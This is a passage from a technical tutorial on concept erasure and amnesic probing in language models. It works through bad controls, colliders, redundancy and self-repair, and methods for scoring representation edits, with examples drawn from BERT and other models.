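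Erasing part of speech before the middle layer gives the correct result: M becomes 0.8U, and 36% of the output variance changes. But a researcher might see that M has a correlation of 0.6 with part of speech, mistake it for just another correlated feature, and hold it fixed. The regression then gives M a slope of 2 and part of speech a slope of 0. Joint adjustment leaves M unchanged, so no score changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use part of speech.

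The ending in Model 1 also had a slope of 1.2 with nothing held fixed and 0 with the feature held fixed. The correct answer was 0 for the ending but is 1.2 for M. A linear regression on these variables can't distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to find out whether the model computes the feature from the concept.

Holding a rough measure of M fixed also removes some of the real effect. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as controlling for a mediator or for a downstream proxy of one. If the measure of M has a reliability of 0.5, holding it fixed leaves 61% of the real effect. The calculation is the same as in the previous section, where a control with that reliability left 61% of the bias.

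Holding M fixed makes sense if we want to know whether the readout uses part of speech other than through M. But Cinelli and colleagues warn that this fails if something else affects both M and the score. Suppose the readout computes 2M + U, where U also affects M. Among words with the same M, those with a higher Z must have a lower U, so the regression gives part of speech a slope of −0.75. The correct slope is 0, because the readout uses part of speech only through M.

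Ordinary erasure avoids the problem because it removes everything the concept linearly predicts, including the part of M that it predicts. Pfeuffer and colleagues count this as a drawback in medicine, since age-related brain changes may actually affect disease risk. But we want to remove that part when testing whether a model relies on a concept by any route.

In the running example, the ending can be either kind of feature depending on the sense of "relies on", so we have to choose the sense before choosing what to hold fixed. For input reliance, the ending is mostly a mediator, because changing a word's part of speech usually changes its ending. Holding the ending fixed would then hide a real effect. For reliance on an internal variable, we should hold the ending fixed, because neither stored number affects the other.

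### When a consequence is still worth holding fixed

Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, describes two situations in which it may be better to adjust for a consequence of the treatment than to leave it out. In the first, the consequence stands in for an earlier variable that nobody recorded, as when a student's scores in the second year of high school stand in for scores before high school. In the second, the groups differ a lot on a consequence that the treatment should hardly have affected, which suggests that the groups already differed before the treatment.

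The first situation is common in networks. Suppose nobody recorded the word endings, but a later layer contains a feature L = C + 0.2Z, which is the ending number shifted slightly by part of speech. For a model that computes S = C, the true slope on part of speech is 0. We get 0.6 with no control and −0.2 with L held fixed, so holding L fixed brings the estimate closer to the true slope, which lies between the two results. This improvement depends on the shift being small. With L = C + Z, the estimate would be −1, which is worse than using no control. Rosenbaum therefore advises checking how the conclusion changes under a range of assumptions about how strongly the treatment affects the control.

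### When the feature depends on two things

Suppose Z and C are independent and K is a collider, with K = Z + C + noise, where each of the three terms has variance 1. For example, K might be how surprising a word is, given its part of speech (Z) and its position in the sentence (C). The model uses only position, so S = C. Erasing part of speech without holding any other concept fixed leaves S unchanged, which is the correct result.

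Now hold K fixed. Subtracting Z from K leaves C + noise, and half of its variance comes from C, so the best linear prediction of C is half of it:

predicted C = 0.5K − 0.5Z

The regression therefore gives part of speech a slope of −0.5, although the model doesn't use it and it isn't correlated with anything the model uses. If two words are equally surprising and one has a surprising part of speech, the other probably has a surprising position.

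Joint adjustment for K would edit the representation to match this false slope by adding 0.5Z to the stored position number. The score would change by a quarter of its original variance. The edited model would then depend on part of speech, although the original model did not.

In a medical example from Cinelli and colleagues, babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, the babies of smokers die less often. A plausible explanation is that smoking is only one cause of low birth weight. If the mother of such a baby did not smoke, the cause is more likely to be something like malnutrition or a birth defect, which can also raise the risk of death.

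### Filtering the examples

Keeping only examples with a certain value of K has much the same effect as holding K fixed. For instance, a researcher may keep only the questions that a model answered correctly, so that performance starts high enough for the erasure to lower it. Correctness is a collider, because it depends both on what the model reads and on what determines the right answer.

Suppose Z and C are independent and each is +1 or −1. The right answer depends on C for half of the questions and on Z for the other half, but the model always answers according to C. It gets all of the first half right. It gets the second half right only when Z and C agree, which happens half the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Z and C therefore always agree in a third of the correct answers and are unrelated in the rest. The correlation between them is 0.33 among the correct answers, compared with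 0 in the full data. An eraser for Z fitted only on the correct answers changes 11% of the output variance, even though the model never uses Z.

Fitting the eraser on all the examples avoids this. If the researcher still measures accuracy only on the questions the model got right, accuracy starts at 100%, so any edit can only lower it. The random edits used for comparison have to run on the same questions.

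Filtering on the score alone, for example by keeping only confident answers, is less risky. If the concept has no effect on the score and nothing else connects them, the filter can't create a relation between them, but it can still distort the size of a real one. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that such filtering may partly explain why men in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States seem to have become shorter while living conditions improved. Some of the records cover only soldiers, and taller men may have had better options than the army.

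### Early features can also be bad controls

The timing rule treats anything the model computed before the concept as safe to hold fixed, but Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) discuss two kinds of early variable that can do harm. They also report that many researchers recommend collecting as many early variables as possible.

Holding a feature fixed can increase bias if the feature predicts the concept but has no effect of its own on the score. Suppose a feature records whether the previous word is "the". It has a correlation of 0.8 with part of speech, and the readout doesn't use it. Holding it fixed removes 64% of the variation in part of speech. If another feature, unrelated to the previous word, was already biasing the slope, all of its influence now falls on the remaining 36%. The bias grows by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so a bias of 0.2 becomes 0.56. This matters for erasure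 because a search for features that predict the concept label will find many of this kind.

The other kind is an early collider. It depends on two hidden features, one of which affects the concept and the other the score. Holding the collider fixed makes the two features correlated, which in turn makes the concept and the score correlated. The bias is usually small because it depends on the product of four link strengths. If each link has a standardized strength of 0.6, the false slope is only −0.15.

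### Labels derived from the answer

In the BERT experiment, the concept was the part of speech of the word BERT was predicting, so the label was a coarse version of the answer. Explaining people's incomes by their tax brackets would be a similar mistake. The brackets fit well only because they are based on income.

If we ignore words like "mention", which can be more than one part of speech, completely erasing part of speech from the last layer would reduce accuracy from 94% to 32% or less, however the model works inside. This is because predicting the right word also identifies its tag. If the last vector contained no information about the tag, the model could identify the tag no more often than by always guessing the most common one, which is right 32% of the time with the 12 coarse tags. With the 45 fine tags, the limit is 13%.

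Accuracy fell to 62% with the coarse tags, so the erasure must have left some nonlinear information about them. The final step can use that information because choosing the highest of thousands of word scores is nonlinear.

The same argument applies to properties that nobody would call concepts. If we completely erased the first letter of the answer from the last vector, accuracy could be no higher than the share of words that start with the most common letter, but we wouldn't conclude from this that BERT chooses words by their first letters.

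A more detailed test by Elazar and colleagues fits this explanation. For each tag, they erased the distinction between that tag and all the others, using hidden words and the same number of INLP rounds. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for determiners and 1.2 for nouns. Knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, such as "the" and "a", while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Losing the tag would therefore hurt any word predictor more for determiners, whether or not it used grammatical categories.

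The experiment still shows that the information is needed at that point, because the final step receives only the last vector and can't get the tag from anywhere else. But it doesn't show that BERT first computes the part of speech and then uses it to choose a word. A model that predicted "ran" directly, with no separate step for "verb", would also do worse after the erasure.

Three changes would make the test more informative:

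- **Compare with random tags.** The random tags that Elazar and colleagues gave to whole words, and then distrusted, are a fair comparison here, because erasing the real tags also removes information about which word is which. The extra damage from the real tags is better evidence than the whole drop.
- **Erase the tag of a different word**, such as the one before the target. That tag is not a coarse version of the answer.
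- **Erase at an earlier layer**, before the model has settled on a word. When the target word was hidden, erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. We would expect the effect at layer 12 in any case. The effect at layer 3 is more interesting, because probes could read the tag accurately only towards the last layers. However, an edit that early also sends unusual vectors through nine more layers.

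### Erasing several concepts in turn

Researchers often want to know how much each of several concepts contributes, so they erase one after another and record each change. If the concepts are correlated, the results depend on the order.

Suppose the model computes S = Z + C, where Z and C have the usual correlation of 0.6. The variance of S is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. If we apply LEACE to Z first, it removes 1.6Z, whose variance is 2.56, or 80% of the total. Erasing C next removes the remaining C − 0.6Z, which accounts for the other 20% of the variance. In the opposite order, erasing C removes 80% and erasing Z removes 20%, even though Z and C have equal weights in S.

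Oracle erasure has a further problem here, because the second erasure partly undoes the first. The second step subtracts what C alone predicts of C − 0.6Z, leaving 0.36C − 0.6Z, which is correlated with Z again. To erase both concepts with oracle erasure, we have to regress the representation on both labels at once.

Starting afresh for each concept doesn't solve the problem either, because Z and C would then get 80% each, a total of 160%. In the 2020 results, BERT's losses for dependency labels and fine part of speech add up to 169 points, although the most it could lose was 94.

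Economists have the same difficulty when they add controls one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in a slope. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, shows that the credit depends on the order if the controls are correlated with one another, and derives a split that doesn't. It uses the omitted variable formula for several features at once:

1. Regress S on Z alone to get the total slope.
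2. Regress S on Z and all the other features together, and note each feature's slope b.
3. Regress each feature on Z alone, and note the slope d.
4. Credit each feature with b × d. These amounts add up exactly to the difference between the slopes on Z in steps 1 and 2.

We can see the difference by adding word length to Model 1, which computes S = 2C. The readout does not use length. Length and the ending each have variance 1 and a slope of 0.6 on part of speech, and their correlation is 0.5 when part of speech is held fixed. The total slope of S on part of speech is 1.2, all of it due to the ending.

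| Method | Credit to the ending | Credit to word length |
|---|---|---|
| Add length first, then the ending | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Add the ending first, then length | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gelbach's split | 1.2 | 0 |

Adding length first gives it half the credit, even though the model never uses it. Gelbach's split gives it none, because length's slope in the full regression is 0. Software for Gelbach's split already exists. py-econometrics' worked example, *How much do Covariates Matter?*, uses it to estimate how much of the pay gap between men and women is associated with differences in characteristics such as education and experience.

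For erasure with a linear readout, the split shows what makes up the measured change. In the model with S = Z + C, the slope of 1.6 on Z is 1 from Z itself plus 0.6 from C. The slope on C splits the same way with the roles reversed, so the two concepts get equal results, as they should.

The variance of the output can't be divided as naturally. Of the total of 3.2, Z contributes 1, C contributes 1, and the remaining 1.2 exists only because the two are correlated. Reporting that 1.2 as shared is clearer than assigning it to whichever concept came first.

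The split also doesn't distinguish a correlated feature from a mediator. In the two-step version of Model 2, M's credit is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. As Pfeuffer and colleagues note, classical mediation analysis uses the same product to measure an effect that passes through a mediator. The 1.2 is therefore the size of either the bias or the real effect, depending on which way the arrow points.

In a nonlinear network, the slopes may not describe what the model does. A simple alternative for two concepts is to measure behavior with nothing erased, with each concept erased alone, and with both erased. These measurements give the effect of erasing each concept before and after the other. In the example, one would report that each concept accounts for between 20% and 80% of the output variance.

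### A procedure for choosing controls

1. **State the question.** Say which sense of reliance the test is about, and whether effects that pass through other features count.
2. **Draw the assumed order of computation.** Include the concept, the candidate controls, the edited layer, the score and any filter on the examples. The architecture settles some of the arrows, since a later layer can't affect an earlier one. In a model that reads from left to right, a later word also can't affect the vector of an earlier word. But a feature found in a late layer may be a copy of something in the input, so the layer where a probe finds it doesn't settle where it came from.
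3. **Classify each candidate** using the table below. The row on features unrelated to the concept follows *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), which notes that such controls often make an estimate more precise.
4. **Test the doubtful arrows.** Erase the concept just before the layer where the candidate first appears, while holding fixed the earlier features that go with the concept. If the candidate changes, the model probably computes it from the concept. Economists can rarely run a test like this.
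5. **Report the result with and without each control that is still in doubt**, and say which assumption goes with which result.

| The feature | Example | Hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with the concept, and the model may read it | Word ending, for internal-variable reliance | Yes |
| The model computes it from the concept | M | Only to look for effects that bypass it |
| Depends on the concept and on something the model reads | K, or a filter for correct answers | No |
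| Predicts the concept but has no effect of its own on the score | Whether the previous word is "the" | No |
| Affects the score but is unrelated to the concept | U | Optional |
| Comes from the output or the right answer | The model's confidence | No |

For the two-step version of Model 2, a researcher who couldn't tell whether the model computes M from part of speech or M only correlates with it would report both slopes, 1.2 under the first assumption and 0 under the second. Reporting only one would hide that the conclusion about whether the model relies on the concept depends on this assumption.

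## When behavior does not change

Elazar and colleagues write that if erasing a property has little or no effect, one can argue that the property is not a significant part of how the model solves the task. This inference can also fail, because a model can rely on a concept and still behave the same after the concept is erased.

Elazar and colleagues' clearest example of behavior not changing involves phrase boundaries. Erasing them from BERT's last layer hardly changed its predictions, and the researchers suggested that BERT might process this information at an earlier stage. Editing the last layer can't test that suggestion, because the edit affects only the final step from the vector to the word, and the vector already contains the results of whatever the earlier layers did with phrase boundaries.

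The task also affects the result. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so the final step mainly had to copy it. When that word was hidden, erasure had small effects. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. For where phrases start, accuracy was 56.9% after erasing the concept and 57.5% after erasing random directions.

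To test whether the model uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, the researchers also erased them at each layer in turn. When the words were hidden, erasing the starts of phrases had the most effect at layers 5 and 7, although the loss was small, and erasing the ends had the most effect at layer 6. These middle-layer results fit the researchers' suggestion of earlier use. However, the erasure that had no effect was done with visible words, and the researchers warn against comparing the two settings.

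### Two influences that cancel

The measured effect can be exactly zero in a model that uses the concept, as follows from the omitted variable formula given earlier. If the readout computes S = 0.6Z − C, and Z and C have the usual correlation of 0.6, the slope of S on part of speech is 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.

| Words | Stored numbers | S before | Stored numbers after LEACE | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
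| decision, kindness, movement, station | (1, 1) | −0.4 | (0, 0.4) | −0.4 |
| dog | (1, −1) | 1.6 | (0, −1.6) | 1.6 |
| mention (verb) | (−1, 1) | −1.6 | (0, 1.6) | −1.6 |
| eat, write, decide, bring | (−1, −1) | 0.4 | (0, −0.4) | 0.4 |

Erasure removes 0.6Z from the score by deleting the label number and adds 0.6Z back by changing the ending number, so the score stays the same. Oracle erasure, mean projection and SPLICE also leave every score unchanged, because they too move vectors only along σ, which doesn't affect this readout, and more data would not change that.

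Exact cancellation like this is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation can occur without a coincidence. With S = Z − C, for example, the measured slope is 0.4 instead of 1.

The erasure changes no word's score, so splitting its effect by subgroup reveals nothing, and we have to compare the original scores within each subgroup instead. Among words with a noun-like ending, the nouns score −0.4 and the verb "mention" scores −1.6. Among words without one, "dog" scores 1.6 and the verbs score 0.4. Nouns therefore score 1.2 higher than verbs in both groups. An eraser fitted on balanced words also reveals the effect. It deletes only the label number, and this deletion changes 56% of the output variance.

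Splitting the effect helps when a concept raises performance on some examples and lowers it on others, so that the average hardly changes. KL divergence also helps in this case because it is never negative, so it can't cancel across examples. For phrase boundaries in visible words, the KL divergence was 0.01, the same as for random directions, which makes this kind of cancellation unlikely there.

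A large effect can also go unnoticed if it is limited to a small group of words. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech with the target word hidden, accuracy on numerals fell by 7 points, from 40% to 33%. Accuracy on particles, such as the "to" in "to run", fell by 78 points, from 96% to 19%. If a group makes up 1% of the words, a drop of 78 points in that group lowers overall accuracy by less than one point.

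### What a linear eraser leaves for the readout

Suppose a model stores three numbers for each word: its part-of-speech label Z, a number Q that is +1 or −1 regardless of part of speech, and the product QZ. Neither Q nor QZ has any covariance with part of speech, so LEACE deletes only Z. A later layer can still recover Z by multiplying Q by QZ. Linear probes for part of speech fail on the edited vectors, yet a model that uses this recovered label behaves exactly as before.

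Recovering an erased concept may seem impossible at the last layer, where only a linear step remains. A representation has log-linear guardedness if no log-linear model, which turns weighted sums into probabilities as logistic regression does, can predict the concept from it. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) examined whether the answers of a classifier trained on the erased vectors for a different task can still reveal the concept.

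If the second classifier has only two answers, its answer can't reveal the concept as long as no threshold rule on the erased vector predicts that concept. The classifier picks answer A when a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds some threshold and B otherwise. Anyone guessing the concept from the answer can only match A and B to "noun" and "verb" in one order or the other, or ignore the answer. Each of these ways of guessing is itself a threshold rule on the erased vector, so none of them can predict the concept.

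The condition is that the erasure must prevent threshold rules from predicting the concept, which LEACE does not guarantee. The theorem's probes are threshold rules because their probabilities are rounded to one of two fixed values. After LEACE, the sign of the ending number still correctly predicts the part of speech for eight of the ten words, so a two-answer classifier that uses this sign reveals a lot about the concept.

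Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy. If the concept has two equally common values and no linear rule beats guessing by more than ε, then how often the classifier gives each answer can differ between the two groups by at most 4ε, summed over both answers. In the ten words, ε is 0.3, because the best rule gets 80% instead of 50%. A classifier based on the sign of the ending gives answer A to 80% of the nouns and 20% of the verbs, so the difference is 0.6 for each answer and 1.2 in total, which is exactly the limit. For a two-answer readout, it therefore makes sense to report the accuracy of the best linear rule as well as a probe's log loss.

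With more than two answers, the guarantee fails. Take the two numbers Q and QZ from the example above. Nouns sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and verbs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), and no threshold rule on these points can classify more than three-quarters of them correctly if all four are equally common. Now give a classifier four answers with these weights:

| Answer | Weights | Chosen for |
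|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | nouns at (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | verbs at (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | nouns at (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | verbs at (1, −1) |

A noun at (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier chooses answer 1. Answers 1 and 3 always mean "noun", and answers 2 and 4 always mean "verb". Each score is a weighted sum and has no covariance with part of speech. Choosing the largest score is the nonlinear step. The paper proves a general version of this result for data where straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

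After a concept is erased, a language model's word scores carry no linear information about it, but the word the model chooses from thousands of options can still reveal it. This applies directly to amnesic probing. Ravfogel and colleagues note that earlier work, including the original BERT experiment, had implied that a linear word-prediction layer could not recover an erased concept, and they call this a key flaw in the argument.

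They tested this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with RLACE. For 15 pairs of professions, a classifier's choice between the two revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers to assign whatever labels helped reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it. This shows that a multiclass classifier can reveal gender after erasure when trained to do so, but not that an ordinary one would.

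### Kernel-based erasure

One response is to erase the concept from nonlinear features as well. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors by taking their dot product after mapping both into a larger set of features. For vectors of two numbers, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to six features, one of which is the product of the two numbers. The product of Q and QZ is Z, so part of speech is linear again there, and a linear eraser can remove it.

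In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) ran a version of RLACE in such feature spaces. They then trained a network to make the equivalent edit directly to the original vectors, and tested whether new probes could predict gender from its output. Before erasure, probes with every kernel separated male-associated from female-associated GloVe words with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy after erasure with a polynomial kernel.

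| New probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, same settings as the eraser | 59% |
| Polynomial kernel, different settings | 98% |
| Gaussian kernel | 96% |
| Linear | 55% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 49% |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97% |

The eraser worked against the kernel it was fitted with and failed against most others. The small neural network got 97% whichever kernel the researchers used, and combining kernels did not help. *Obliviator* explains that linear erasure in a feature space stops only probes that are linear in the same features, so a probe that combines the features nonlinearly can still detect the concept. In 2026, Saillenfest still described general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

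The table also shows why a single failed probe is weak evidence of complete erasure. Someone who tried only the sigmoid kernel would have concluded that gender was gone. When behavior does not change, a researcher should train several kinds of new probe on the edited vectors, including one at least as flexible as the layers after the edit. The researcher should also confirm that each kind can learn the concept from the original vectors. If any of them can still predict the concept from the edited vectors, the unchanged behavior shows only that the model's behavior did not depend on the concept's linear form.

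### Later layers recompute the concept

In a transformer, attention lets each word's vector take in information from the other words. If we erase part of speech from "ran" in "she ran home" at layer 5, layer 6 may recover it from "she" and "home". Editing every word's vector at that layer makes this harder but can miss other vectors. Elazar and colleagues did not edit the vectors of BERT's special tokens, which mark such things as the end of a sentence, and later layers can use those too.

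How much the later layers recover depends on the input. When the words were visible, later layers recovered most of the part-of-speech information after an early erasure. When the words were hidden and the erasure was at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for guessing. The difference is probably because a visible word's identity survives the erasure and usually determines its part of speech.

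To check whether later layers recompute the concept, a researcher can use concept scrubbing to erase it at every layer. If behavior changes only then, recomputation may have hidden the effect, but the accumulated damage from many edits may also be the cause. To help separate these explanations, the researcher can erase the concept at one layer and train new probes on each later layer. If the probes find the concept again, recomputation is a plausible explanation for the null result. If neither linear nor nonlinear probes find it, something else is responsible.

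### Networks that compensate for a removed part

Most of the evidence on compensation comes from removing components of a network rather than concepts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output for a different prompt, and measured how every later layer's contribution to the model's top answer changed.

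McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less after the removal. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the score lost to the removal. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout can't be the cause, though earlier researchers had suspected it was. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has a weak effect.

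Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, from several models running on ordinary text, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes removing a head raised the score.

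They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalization, which divides a vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components get larger. If normalization raises the correct token's score of 10 by 2%, the added 0.2 offsets two-fifths of a direct loss of 0.5. Erasing a concept can also shorten vectors, so the same thing could happen in amnesic probing even if the model has no backup for the concept.

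A model can rely on a component even when removing it barely changes the model's behavior. A clear example involves sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. The model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

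They also prove that tests on the intact model may miss a backup, because a backup that does nothing while the main part works can have exactly the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant part. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so general disruption does not explain the result.

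*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found a similar pattern in transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but it gets that ratio by dividing by the average drop for one component. Dividing by the sum of the separate drops would give a smaller ratio.

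Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is present before anyone removes anything. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then gradually changed the true-or-false signal in these neurons from full strength to zero to fully reversed, and measured the contributions of later parts of the model.

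Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, which push against the signal in the normal model and push less as it fades. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

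This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, within the range of signals they normally produce. But the researchers had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ for other directions. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. They considered normalization important, but it accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

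A small effect means different things under the two accounts. Suppose a signal adds 1 to the score directly and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the signal then changes the score by 0.3, which correctly measures the signal's total effect on the normal model's output but understates its direct effect. If a dormant backup switches on instead, the normal model depended fully on the signal, and the test misses most of that dependence. Erasing the concept gradually may help distinguish the two. A score that changes steadily suggests a counterweight, while one that falls and then recovers suggests a backup.

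None of these experiments erased a concept, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the effect also occurs for features. LEACE removes every linear copy of a concept within the vector it edits, so a surviving copy must be nonlinear or stored elsewhere, for example at another word or in another layer. To test for such copies, a researcher can erase the concept at each suspected place separately and then at all of them together, with random deletions at the same places for comparison. If the joint effect on the score is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, redundancy is a likely reason for the original null result.

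### How small an effect the test could find

A null result also needs a stated sensitivity. For accuracy, each word is either right or wrong before and after the erasure, and only words that switch carry information about the change. With independent words, the smallest change that a test at the usual 5% level would detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(share of words that switch / number of words)

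If 2% of words switch, the smallest detectable change is 1.8 percentage points with 500 words and 0.4 points with 10,000. A subgroup with 1% of the 10,000 words has only 100, so its smallest detectable change is 4 points. The true limits are larger because words from the same document aren't independent.

The researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and use enough examples to detect it. They can then report the measured change with its confidence interval, next to the spread of results for random directions. A test like the one above could support the conclusion that erasing linear information about phrase boundaries from the last layer changed accuracy on visible words by less than a stated amount, but not the broader conclusion that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries.

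## Checking erasure against cases with a known answer

Erasing a concept can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use the concept, and can leave the output unchanged even if it does. Researchers can't directly tell when either has happened in a trained language model, because they don't already know whether the model uses the concept. So it makes sense to try the method first on cases where they do know. They can establish the answer by changing the input itself and recording how the output changes, or by building the model so that they decide in advance whether it uses the concept.

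A weaker check is to test only whether the edit changed the representation as intended. This tests the second and third premises of the original argument, but does not show whether the conclusion about use is right.

### Switching a concept instead of removing it

Several of these checks compare erasure with edits that switch a concept to another value, such as from singular to plural. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced one called AlterRep, which builds on INLP:

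1. Run INLP and keep the directions its probes used.
2. Split the vector into its parts along those directions and a remainder.
3. Flip the sign of any part that lies on the wrong side for the desired value.
4. Multiply all these parts by a chosen strength α, and add the remainder back.

With α = 1 and one round of INLP, AlterRep turns "decision" in the ten-word example from (1, 1) into (−1, 1), the vector for the verb "mention". The model computes S = 2C, so its score stays at 2, which is the right result for a model that ignores part of speech. With two rounds, AlterRep also flips the ending number. The vector becomes (−1, −1), the same as for "eat", and the score falls to −2. Switching therefore has the same bias from correlated features as erasure.

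Switching has the advantage that both new vectors belong to real words, whereas no word has the vectors (0, 0) or (0, 0.4) that erasure produces. Switching may therefore keep the representation closer to what the later layers normally receive, although a large α can still push the vector well outside the usual range.

Switching also gives a sharper prediction than erasure, because it tests whether the output follows the concept's value rather than how the model does without the concept. If a model has to choose between "is" and "are", general damage should push its accuracy towards 50%, while a successful switch should push it towards zero.

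Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT keeps track of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". They hid the verb and edited its vector to indicate that it was inside the clause, which should make "are" more likely. They also predicted no effect in sentences without a relative clause or in sentences where both nouns have the same number. To keep grammatical number out of the edit, they found its directions using past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural.

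At layer 7, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb from about 8% to about 22%. It had no significant effect in the sentences where none was predicted, and edits along random directions did not reproduce this pattern. Probes could detect the clause boundaries at every layer, but the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers. An effect limited to the predicted sentences is better evidence that the model uses the concept than a general drop in accuracy, because damage to the model would be unlikely to affect only those sentences.

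In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) instead use gradients to switch concepts. They repeatedly make the small change to the vector that most improves a probe's prediction of the desired value, until the prediction stops improving. The probe can be nonlinear, so the edit can change information that AlterRep would miss. But Davies and Khakzar warn that such edits make it hard to distinguish the concept's effect from the effect of collateral damage.

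### Scoring edits for completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues compared six editing methods on verb agreement in BERT, with the verb hidden from the model. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the target property is the grammatical number of "boy" and the other property is the number of "keys".

They scored the edits with the checking probes mentioned earlier, which they call validation probes. They trained these on balanced sentences, and trained the probes that guided the edits on different sentences. Before any edit at the last layer, the validation probes were right 99.4% of the time for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

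The scores use the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, this is how much the probability of either value differs between the two sets.

- **Completeness of a switch** is 1 minus the distance between the probe's prediction and full certainty in the new value. If the probe gives the new value 90%, completeness is 0.9.
- **Completeness of a removal** is 1 − δ × k/(k − 1), where k is the number of possible values and δ is the distance between the probe's prediction and equal probabilities for all of them. If the probe still gives one of two values 90%, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.
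- **Selectivity** is 1 minus the distance between the probe's predictions for the other property before and after the edit, divided by the largest distance possible. If they go from 90% to 60% for one value, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S). It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing can't score well by being perfectly selective.

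The table shows results at BERT's last layer, with each method set to the strength at which it was most reliable. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient-based. FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
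| AutoAttack | Switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, and no method did well on both completeness and selectivity at every layer. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers may store the relevant information less linearly. INLP and RLACE came last at nearly every layer. The researchers conclude that removing a concept is far less reliable than switching it.

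More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's behavior more. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before editing, and at most strengths AlterRep reduced this by nearly 100 points. BERT then almost always chose the wrong form, as it should after a successful switch. But at the last layer, the subject's number is practically a coarse version of the answer, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't show how BERT worked the answer out. The gradient-based methods reduced accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were less selective, so a bigger effect on behavior doesn't mean the edit is better.

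### Can probes judge other probes?

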